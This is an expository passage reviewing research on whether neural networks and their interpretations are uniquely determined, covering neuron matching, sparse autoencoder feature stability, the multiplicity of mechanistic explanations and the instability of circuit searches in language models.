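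This is an assignment problem. We compute the similarity of every neuron in network 1 to every neuron in network 2 and look for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Picking the most similar pair first may not work. Suppose the similarities are:

| | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Neuron B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Pairing A with C leaves B with D, for a total of 1.0, while pairing A with D and B with C gives 1.6. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing efficiently, even for thousands of neurons.

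Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa's *Git Re-Basin* (2022) matches the neurons of two networks by comparing either their activity on the training data or their weights. Matching by activity gives a separate assignment problem for each layer. The layers have to be solved together when matching by weights, because reordering one layer also rearranges the input weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that this joint problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers. Trying every ordering is impractical, since three hidden layers of 512 neurons have about 10³⁴⁹⁸ of them. Their algorithm instead finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, and repeats this until nothing changes.

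To check whether the matching worked, they moved in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and measured the loss along the way. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds what the two ends would lead us to expect. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights and L is the loss, a common definition is

B = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [ L(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) − λL(θ₁) − (1 − λ)L(θ₂) ]

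The earlier example f(x) = 2·relu(x) − relu(x − 1) shows why the order of neurons matters. If we average the parameters of f with those of a copy whose neurons are swapped, both neurons get input weight 1, bias −0.5 and output weight 0.5, so the averaged network computes relu(x − 0.5). For the training points, where the outputs should be 0, 2 and 4, it gives 0, 0.5 and 2.5. Its mean squared error is 1.5, although both original networks have an error of zero. Swapping the neurons back before averaging removes this barrier.

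In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks found by ordinary training could be connected without a barrier once their neurons were reordered correctly. Ainsworth and colleagues provided the first strong evidence for this when they reduced the barrier to zero between two independently trained ResNets, a type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. According to *Mode Combinability* (2023), these results held only for networks with a particular kind of normalisation and 16 or 32 times the usual width. Jordan and colleagues soon relaxed the condition on normalisation. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed weights that no reordering can connect without a barrier, so the absence of a barrier depends on which solutions training finds and is not a property of the architecture.

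### Transformers need rotations too

Matching transformers requires allowing for rotations as well as reordering. Transformer layers read from and add to a shared vector for each token, called the residual stream. The model normalises this vector before each layer reads it, commonly by rescaling it by a factor that depends only on its length. Rotating a vector does not change its length, so we can rotate the residual stream and adjust the surrounding weights without affecting the output. One training run may therefore represent in one dimension what another spreads over several, and no one-to-one pairing of dimensions would match them.

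Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, allowed such rotations when matching small transformers. They estimated the alignment either from the weights alone or by training it to lower the loss between the two networks. These are the barriers they measured:

| Alignment | Images, CIFAR-10 | Images, CIFAR-100 | Text, GPT-2 style |
|---|---|---|---|
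| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching by activity | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Reordering only, trained | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| With rotations, from weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| With rotations, trained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Reordering alone removed 73% of the barrier on CIFAR-10 and 64% in the language models. With trained rotations, the figures were 100% and 91%. The language models' loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token. A barrier of 4.35 therefore means that the worst network on the line typically gives that token about 77 times less probability than the originals do, and a barrier of 0.41 means about a third less. The language result comes from a single pair of six-layer models, so it may not hold for larger ones. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that reordering also connects models that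 send each input to a few of many subnetworks.

A zero barrier between two aligned networks does not mean that they compute the same function. Alignment by symmetries leaves each network's function unchanged, so the two networks still disagree on the same inputs as before. For example, f and the earlier g(x) = 2·relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 2) are different functions that fit the same three training points. Along the line from f to g, the second neuron's bias and output weight both change from −1 to −2, and the loss never exceeds 0.021. The barrier between f and its reordered copy was 1.5, about 70 times as high, although those two networks compute the same function.

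A low barrier also does not establish that the matching found the right pairs. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) shows that making networks wider steadily improves the average of two of them, until it performs as well as the originals without any reordering. Symmetry does explain most of the distance that hinders naive averaging, at least in these small models, but how similarly the matched neurons function is a separate question.

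### Do the same features recur?

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers study features instead. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activity of a trained model. It learns a long list of directions and rewrites each activity vector as a sum of a few of them, with non-negative coefficients. Each direction, together with its coefficients, is a feature. For example, one feature might be active on percent signs and another on adverbs of frequency.

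The model is fixed in these studies, so if two autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn different features, the ambiguity is in the description of the model, not in its weights.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that the features an autoencoder learns depend substantially on its random seed. An autoencoder has one set of weights that detects features and another that holds their directions. They counted a feature as shared if both sets matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. On the larger Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of features appeared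 in only one autoencoder. Many of these had good verbal descriptions, so a feature can be easy to describe without being reproducible. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder usefully divides up the model's activity but does not list the features the model truly uses.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, replied that much higher consistency is possible, and reported 0.80 for Pythia-160M. This is the average cosine similarity of matched directions under the settings that gave the highest consistency, so it is not comparable with the 42%, which is the share of features that match. Common features were more consistent than rare ones, with average similarities ranging from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent.

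Song and colleagues also argue theoretically that suitable data determine the features, up to order and scale, if each activity vector is a sum of at most k features and no two such sums coincide. In artificial data built this way, the autoencoders recovered the true features almost perfectly. But when the autoencoder had room for 160 features and only 80 existed, similarity to the true features was still 0.95, while similarity between runs fell to 0.77. Several learned directions could represent the same true feature, and different runs learned different ones. Spare neurons cause the same problem in an ordinary network.

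Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Matching features by direction alone, with the same threshold of 0.7, they found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Training on more data reduced this unstable group to about 8% of features.

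The unstable features were individually unpredictable, but together they covered much the same subspace in every run, just as different pairs of non-parallel arrows can describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect by placing 20 artificial features in a single plane, where each reappeared only about 25% of the time, though they do not claim that this explains every unstable feature. Removing the unstable features also hurt GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

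The type of autoencoder also matters, but the studies disagree about which type gives the most consistent features. Song and colleagues got the most consistent features from TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k largest coefficients. Paulo and Belrose found these less stable than an older type that penalises large coefficients. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same, but in their experiments the older type reconstructed the activity less accurately.

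However, similar directions need not have similar effects. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from an image model, separately removed the matching feature found by another seed's autoencoder, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed, and no pair passed when Li shuffled the matches. In the worst setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with good matches on both sets of weights still failed.

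Li also tried to reproduce each feature's effect with a weighted combination of all the features in the other autoencoder. This should work if the two autoencoders differ only in how they divide the same contribution. For poorly matched pairs, at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 attempts in each setting succeeded. Shared subspaces are therefore probably not enough to make the effects of features interchangeable, at least in these image models.

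Autoencoders that reconstruct activity almost equally well can also learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders trained on 25 to 50 million tokens often reconstructed activity almost as well as those trained on 500 million, but many of their features differed. Before attributing a behaviour to a feature from a single autoencoder, researchers should at least check that the feature, and the effect of removing it, recur when the autoencoder is retrained with another seed.

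### Equal scores, different functions

Comparing two networks' predictions is simpler than comparing their weights or features. If the networks give different outputs for even one input, no symmetry relates them. Networks with similar test scores can still give different outputs. Two classifiers that are each right on 90% of the inputs may make exactly the same mistakes or disagree on up to 20% of the inputs.

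Language models trained from different seeds usually get similar scores. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty training runs, found that accuracy was generally consistent among models of the same size. The only two outliers were runs with 410 million weights whose loss had spiked during training. Measures of gender bias varied much more, but the study attributes this to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models. A difference in scores on a noisy test is therefore weak evidence of a difference in behaviour.

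The runs differ in finer comparisons. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested whether models trained from three seeds ranked grammatical sentences above ungrammatical ones, in 3,264 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training configuration. It converted accuracy to a score between 0 and 1 and measured the gap between the best and worst seeds. The median gap was 0.02, but in a tenth of the cases it was at least 0.16. The gaps tended to be larger for phenomena the models had learned less well.

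Fehlauer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared next-word probabilities across training runs. The runs agreed sooner and more reliably on function words such as "the" and "of" than on content words. Both studies suggest that training determines a model's behaviour well where the data offer plenty of evidence, and less well elsewhere.

The differences can be larger on new kinds of data, a problem that *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) examines in medical imaging. If two copies of the same design trained from different seeds can differ by a statistically significant amount, a significant difference between single copies of two designs does not show that one design is better. The study's simulations add variation between seeds to the usual statistical test, which raises the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms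 another.

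## Counting every explanation of a small network

Even when we know every weight of a trained network, we may not know which algorithm it runs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks so small that a computer could list candidate explanations and check them one by one. They held the behaviour and the standards for a valid explanation fixed, and counted the explanations that met those standards.

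Méloux and colleagues study mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover human-readable algorithms from trained networks. A mechanistic explanation consists of an algorithm and its location in the network. They call two explanations of the same behaviour incompatible if they involve different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places.

### Two strategies and their tests

Researchers can begin with the location. They look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour on its own, and then try to interpret its neurons. The circuit error measures how well the first step went:

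circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree) / (all inputs)

A circuit with an error of zero is called "perfect". For the second step, Méloux and colleagues require a consistent mapping. A mapping translates a neuron's activity into the value of a variable in the algorithm, for example 0 below some threshold and 1 above it. We can get a variable's value in two ways. We can run the network up to the corresponding neuron and translate its activity, or we can translate the activities of the neurons that feed into it and apply the algorithm's next step to the results. The mapping is consistent if the two values always match.

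The other strategy begins with the algorithm. Researchers propose one and search for neurons that behave like its variables. To test a match, they run the network on one input, the source, and record the activity of the chosen neurons. They then run it on a second input, the base, but overwrite those neurons with the recorded activity. They do the same to the corresponding variable of the algorithm and compare the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of all pairs for which the outputs agree:

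IIA = (1/n²) · Σ_b Σ_s [A(b, s) = F(b, s)]

Here n is the number of possible inputs. A(b, s) is the algorithm's output for base b when the variable takes its value from source s, and F(b, s) is the network's output after the matching overwrite. The bracket equals 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise.

The function XOR is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for it computes OR (at least one input is 1) and NAND (not both are 1), and outputs 1 if both results are 1. Suppose we think that a certain neuron holds the value of OR. With base (0, 0) and source (0, 1), OR changes from 0 to 1 while NAND stays at 1, so the algorithm's output changes from 0 to 1. The network's output should change in the same way when we overwrite the neuron with its value from the source. There are 16 pairs of base and source, and a neuron with no effect on the output would still agree with the algorithm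 on 11 of them. An IIA of 69% is therefore no evidence that the neuron holds OR, and Méloux and colleagues accept only 100%.

### The XOR network

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, trained to compute XOR. They listed all its circuits and ran each one with every other neuron and connection deleted. Of these circuits, 85 were perfect.

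They then went through each perfect circuit layer by layer and looked for logic gates that fitted the neurons' activities. They counted two interpretations that differed only in which activity they labelled 0 and which 1 as the same, and they ignored the possibility that several neurons jointly represent one variable. They still found 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.

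The algorithm-first search covered only two candidate algorithms, and both had perfect matches in the network. Together they had 159 perfect minimal mappings, not counting any mapping contained in a larger one.

As the width of the hidden layers increased from 2 to 5, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. The circuit-first numbers are lower bounds, because the search in these experiments covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network's components. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

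Spare capacity probably accounts for part of this. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of width 3 to compute different numbers of logic gates at once. The number of explanations per network fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, and did not change significantly beyond four.

Changing the training helped less. Training to a much lower loss modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations, so training is not the source of the ambiguity.

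Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in MNIST. Its first hidden layers had 128 neurons each, but its last ones had only three. The researchers isolated these narrow layers, fed them the activity that the training images produced, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Each can be attached to the entire earlier part, so the full network has at least 3,209 circuits that reproduce its behaviour on those images. The ambiguity therefore does not depend on having only four possible inputs. But the isolated layers are about as narrow as the toy networks, so the experiment is weak evidence about wide layers.

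### What the explanations disagree about

These totals overstate the disagreement, partly because a perfect circuit need not be minimal. If a perfect circuit gains a connection that doesn't change its output, it is still perfect, and the totals include both versions.

The interpretations overlap too. A second XOR network of the same shape has 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations, and Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one of its circuits. In two of these, the neurons of the first hidden layer compute NAND and NOR (neither input is 1). One neuron in the second layer computes P, which is 0 only if NAND is 1 and NOR is 0. The other computes Q, which is 1 if NAND or NOR is 1.

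| Inputs | NAND | NOR | P | Q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is "not P" in the first interpretation and "Q and not P" in the second. These differ only when P and Q are both 0, which no input produces, so they give the same result in every row.

However, an interchange intervention can produce it. If the base is (1, 1) and we copy P's neuron from a run on (0, 1), both values are 0. The first interpretation then predicts an output of 1 and the second predicts 0, so at least one of them is wrong about the network. This part of the ambiguity comes from a weak test, since both interpretations met the standard only because consistency, as applied here, covers just the combinations that ordinary inputs produce.

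Other interpretations differ in the threshold they use to separate 0 from 1. One neuron in the first layer computes NAND if the threshold is −0.003 and NOR if it is 0.321. Its activity is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. It therefore roughly counts the 1s, but NAND treats the first two cases as the same and NOR treats the last two as the same. The 24 interpretations use only six sets of thresholds, and the four that share a set differ only on combinations that never occur, as in the example with P and Q.

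The algorithms are also similar to each other. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 logical formulas for XOR on this second network, and four had perfect mappings. Two of them, "OR and NAND" and "not (AND or NOR)", are by De Morgan's law the same formula with the intermediate values negated. The other two are also negated versions of each other, and they add a redundant second check of OR. All four express the same idea, that at least one input is 1 but not both.

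The location is still ambiguous. In the formula "OR and NAND", either of two first-layer neurons can serve as OR, and overwriting either one alone has the predicted effect for all 16 pairs. Both assignments are correct for this network. They conflict only if we insist that just one neuron computes OR, much as two copies of a split neuron conflict only if we insist on attributing their joint contribution to one of them.

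A theorem in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) helps to separate harmless differences from real ones. It covers explanations in which each concept corresponds to its own block of coordinates. Recoding the values within a block, or reordering the coordinates, preserves every such explanation, as long as we keep track of which block belongs to which concept. Any other invertible change breaks at least one explanation. Negating an intermediate value, as in De Morgan's law, is a recoding within a block.

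Their example of a harmful change has two binary variables, x₁ and x₂, and replaces x₁ with y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂. In the old coordinates, we can set x₁ to 0 without looking at x₂. In the new ones, the same operation means copying x₂ into y₁, so it no longer sets a variable to a fixed value. Explanations related by such a change can differ in what they imply we can alter independently.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead compare whole families of networks. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test this, they built 100 variant transformers for each of six known algorithms that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. They then scored pairs of algorithms on the similarity of their variants' internal activity. The score averaged 0.43 among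 the four algorithms based on sorting, but only 0.01 between those and the two based on counting. Broadly different algorithms can therefore produce measurably different internal activity. But for an ordinary trained model, the method generates variants by altering components outside a known circuit, so someone has to find a trustworthy circuit first.

### How much freedom the mapping has

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to neurons directly. In larger networks a variable is often spread over many neurons, so researchers first pass a layer's activity through an invertible function, called an alignment map, and look for the variable in the new coordinates. They usually restrict the map to rotations and train it to maximize the IIA.

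The test becomes meaningless if the map can be any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task can then be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task. They assume that the possible inputs form a countable set, that no layer gives two inputs the same activity, that every layer can reach every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

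Roughly, the map works like a lookup table that carries out the algorithm itself, whatever the network does. Each input produces a distinct activity, so the map can recover the input, compute the algorithm's variable from it and store the result in a separate coordinate. When an experimenter overwrites that coordinate, the inverse map only has to turn the changed coordinates into some activity that leads to the desired output, and such an activity exists by assumption.

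Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one set of experiments, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found something and Kristi gave it away, and has to name Juana as the recipient. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised Pythia models, which cannot do the task. The IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. For one other algorithm, on a different task, the IIA stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps, so a map that exists in theory may be hard to learn in practice.

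This theorem does not apply when the maps are restricted to linear functions, but some false matches can still occur. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a map can combine two unrelated directions. Suppose a coordinate g is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman" and has no effect on the verb that follows. A second coordinate, n, makes the verb plural when it is positive, and it is −0.5 for both subjects. A rotation of the coordinates can place one new axis diagonally between g and n. Copying the diagonal coordinate from the sentence about the woman into the one about the man raises both g and n by 1. The verb becomes plural because n is now 0.5, so the subject's gender appears to control the number of the verb.

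A plausible hypothesis can have the same problem. The language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and one proposed algorithm has a variable for carrying the one. If we replace this variable in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, the answer should drop from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not produce this effect reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map could, using just two dimensions. Yet when the researchers removed those two dimensions, accuracy was still 98.8%, close to what it was after removing two random ones. This is strong evidence that the model does not use these dimensions to carry, but it is not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

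This failure is different from the one Méloux and colleagues counted. Even if only one map had passed the test, it could still have been spurious, so uniqueness and correctness need separate checks.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Some would say an explanation only needs to be useful. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this view with an earlier dispute. Makelov and colleagues had warned that some interventions activate pathways that are normally dormant, and so misrepresent how a model works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the resulting explanations still predict and control the model. This is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to control one particular network, because if two neurons both allow the desired change, they can use either.

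Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, develop a more demanding version. They compare the theorem about unrestricted maps to an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements any computation. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, but not that all of these algorithms explain it well. A good explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training, so the map that failed on unseen names would not qualify.

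Prediction is less helpful for the XOR network because it has only four possible inputs apart from noise, and all the perfect circuits already give the right answer for each. Geiger and colleagues concede that for a single, precisely delimited behaviour of a single system, it is hard to see what one could demand beyond a causal alignment. There may then be no way to single out one alignment, and I see no practical loss in that as long as nobody presents one as the only one.

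Stricter causal tests could rule out some of the surplus explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that the full theory of causal abstraction, from which IIA derives, requires an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states, including those outside the circuit. An explanation could leave out a neuron only if that neuron were shown to make no causal difference. This requirement would probably eliminate many of the 45,543 interpretations, because the researchers checked them only against ordinary inputs. It would not distinguish between explanations that differ by a harmless recoding, and its strictness would still depend on which alignment maps it allows.

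Another option is to prefer simpler explanations, but in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss an otherwise different explanation. Geiger and colleagues make a better case for simple algorithms by arguing that trained networks tend towards compressible solutions, so a compact description is more likely to hold for new inputs. This argument is about prediction, and it cannot decide between two equally simple explanations, such as those that place OR in different neurons. Sutter and colleagues also find no principled way to decide how much complexity in an alignment map a given gain in IIA justifies.

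Researchers can also apply several tests at once. Méloux and colleagues favour this, citing a framework that Vilas and colleagues based on cognitive neuroscience. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging mechanistic claims on five criteria. The carrying example shows why using several tests helps, since the two dimensions passed the intervention test and only removing them raised doubts. Still, several explanations may pass every test. Physicists accept a similar situation in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

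The most obvious objection to this result is that the networks are tiny. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem should disappear. There is now some evidence that it persists. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons in three pretrained language models. For 3 of 10, 7 of 10 and 7 of 8 questions respectively, separate subsets could each change the model's preferred answer.

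## Repeating circuit searches in language models

Language models have too many possible circuits to list. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is small by current standards, has 32,491 connections, or edges, along which the output of one attention head or block of ordinary neurons can reach the input of another. The number of possible circuits therefore has more than 9,700 digits. Researchers instead use search methods that return a single circuit. To find out whether it is the only one, they repeat the search with other data or settings and compare the results.

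### Activation patching

Most of these searches rely on activation patching, which measures how much one component matters for one answer. A standard test case is indirect object identification. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". Patching is the interchange intervention from the previous section, with this prompt as the base. The source is a corrupted prompt that, as Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, lacks the information needed for the answer, such as one in which a third name replaces the second "John". The researcher copies one component's activity from the corrupted run into the original one, and the component's effect is the resulting change in the output. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define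 it as

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x))

Here x is the original prompt, x′ the corrupted one, and Mₑ(x) the activity of component e on x. Y is the output, such as the difference between the model's scores for "Mary" and "John".

The earlier network, relu(relu(x) + relu(y) − 1), outputs 2 on the input (3, 0). If we replace the first neuron's activity of 3 with 0, its value on the corrupted input (0, 0), the output falls to 0, so the effect is −2. With (2, 0) as the corrupted input, the effect would be −1. If the original input is (3, 2) and the corrupted one is (0, 2), the output falls from 4 to 1 and the effect is −3. The effect depends on both inputs but has exactly one value for any given pair, so in the terms of Méloux and colleagues, it is identifiable for a fixed prompt and a fixed corruption.

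Exact patching is slow. It takes two runs per edge and prompt, or about 6.5 million runs for GPT-2 small and 100 prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect from a gradient instead:

S ≈ (Mₑ(x′) − Mₑ(x)) · ∂Y/∂Mₑ

A single backward pass gives the gradients for all edges. But the estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate, which is often false. For the inputs (3, 0) and (0, 0), the gradient is 1 and the activity changes by −3, so the estimate is −3. The true effect is −2, because the output stops falling once the neuron's activity drops below 1.

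A refinement called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and original states. In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the way and 1 for the rest, so its average is 2/3, which gives the correct effect of −2. A version that needs less computation averages the gradient at only the two end points and gives −1.5.

### From single effects to a circuit

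A circuit should explain a behaviour on many prompts, so the usual search averages each edge's effect over a dataset and keeps the edges whose average exceeds a cutoff. The resulting circuit can change with the mix of inputs, even if the network stays the same and every effect is computed exactly. In the example, the first neuron's effect has a size of 2 on one kind of input and 3 on another. If both kinds are equally common, the average is 2.5, and a cutoff of 2.4 puts the neuron in the circuit. If the first kind makes up two thirds of the data, the average is 2.33 and the neuron is left out.

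Méloux and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly, on two tasks, and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For the gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, so edges close to the cutoff can easily enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change.

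### Backup components

Patching one component at a time also fails when another can take its place. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that copy the correct name to the output. They also found backup heads, which normally do little but largely restore the answer when researchers ablate the main heads. McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation in 2023 and called it the Hydra effect.

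Suppose head A adds a = 1 to the score of the correct answer, and head B adds relu(1 − a), which is 0 while A is intact. The total is 1. If we ablate A, B adds the missing 1 and the total is still 1. Ablating B alone also leaves the total at 1, but ablating both heads reduces it to 0.

Ablating A has an effect of 0 if B can respond, but an effect of 1 if we hold B at its original activity. If we remove the heads one after the other and average over the two possible orders, each head gets a score of ½. These scores measure different things, so a score for a single head means little unless the researcher says whether the other components could respond. The same is true of scores for single neurons, including those that adjust a model's confidence.

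Backups can also make a search return different circuits. ACDC, a widely used method, tests edges one by one and deletes those whose removal barely changes the output. If it tests A first, it deletes A and then has to keep B, while testing B first has the opposite result. The two circuits have no head in common, although they come from the same network. Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that this happens often, and that small differences in the data determine which of several workable routes the search keeps.

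Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that redundancy is part of a model's normal operation, not just a response to damage. They searched GPT-2 small for a circuit that identifies indirect objects when all edges outside it are set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, about twice as many as expected by chance. Both scored the correct name above the incorrect one on every test prompt. One search returned a circuit of three edges, and removing any one of those edges still left good circuits.

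These results show that more than one small circuit can perform the task. They are weaker evidence about what the intact model does, because an optimiser that can switch off any of 32,491 edges might assemble a working circuit that the model does not normally use.

### New prompts and new settings

Méloux and colleagues tested how much circuits change when the data change. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were indirect object identification, subject–verb agreement and "greater than", in which the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt. They made 100 datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement and ran the circuit search on each. In a separate test, they generated new prompts of the same kind.

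Overlap was measured with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. A circuit's error is the share of prompts on which its answer differs from the full model's.

| Task and model | Overlap, resampled prompts | Overlap, new prompts | Error, resampled prompts | Error, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 11% | 3% |
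| Indirect object, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 66% | 15% |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8% | 6% |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 80% | 77% |
| Greater than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 21% | 24% |

Across all models and tasks, the average overlap was 0.56 with resampled prompts and 0.79 with new ones. A second laboratory would probably generate its own prompts, so the higher figure may be more relevant.

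Some of the instability comes from circuits that do not reproduce the model's behaviour. For indirect objects in Llama, the circuits from resampled prompts disagreed with the model two thirds of the time, so differences between them show that the search is unreliable, not that the behaviour has several good explanations. The perfect overlap for grammatical agreement in GPT-2 small is not very informative either, because almost every setting returned a circuit with a single edge.

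Changing the search settings gave better evidence. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, one variant of EAP-IG returned 5 edges and another returned 20. The two circuits shared only one edge, yet their errors were 10% and 11%. Still, the searches selected some edges much more often than others. When Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings together for the "greater than" task in the same model, 330 circuits used only 464 of the 32,491 edges, and the most common edge appeared in 92% of the circuits.

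Méloux and colleagues stress that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but does not prove it, since more data or better estimates might reduce the instability. They studied only the EAP family of search methods on three simple tasks, and calculated exact effects only for GPT-2 small. Their overlap measure counts every edge equally and could miss a stable core. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

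### Seven analytic choices

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about the same model if they made different but defensible choices. Using GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification task, Mahale varied seven choices: the search method, the type of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the measure of a circuit's quality, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed used to select them. Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the analysis plan in advance.

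One search method crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 combinations. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. For the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a short claim about where in the model the behaviour lies and how widely it is spread, such as "late layers, sparse". If n_c circuits out of N lead to claim c, the probability that two randomly chosen circuits lead to different claims is

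F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

The result was 73.2%. The most common claim, based on 41.1% of the circuits, was that the behaviour is widely distributed and mainly in early layers. The second most common, based on 28.5%, was that it is sparse and in late layers. Half of all pairs of circuits shared no more than about 4% of their edges.

The two leading claims may be compatible, although Mahale regards them as contradictory. A search that ranks edges and keeps the best ones produces nested circuits, so a small circuit in the late layers can be part of a large one in which early layers dominate. Circuit size therefore has to be held constant. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges and dropped size from the claim, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Among random circuits of the same sizes, 38.2% of pairs disagreed, so the searches did find something about the model.

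The 27.1% is an average over very different cases. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 edges led to the same claim, while at each smaller size, 34% to 58% of circuit pairs led to different claims. The agreement among large circuits means little, because random circuits with at least 1,000 edges also lead to a single claim. They touch every component of the model, so the program describes them all the same way.

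No single choice accounted for most of the disagreement. If the analysts agreed on how to measure a circuit's quality, disagreement fell from 73.2% to 59.4%, but agreeing on any other choice lowered it by at most about three percentage points. Fixing the random seed made almost no difference.

Mahale notes that the study covers one model, one task and only the options in one software library. The rule for discarding circuits also removed 0.3% of the circuits for one quality measure and 78% for another, so about half of the remaining circuits came from a single measure.

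### Different circuits that work equally well

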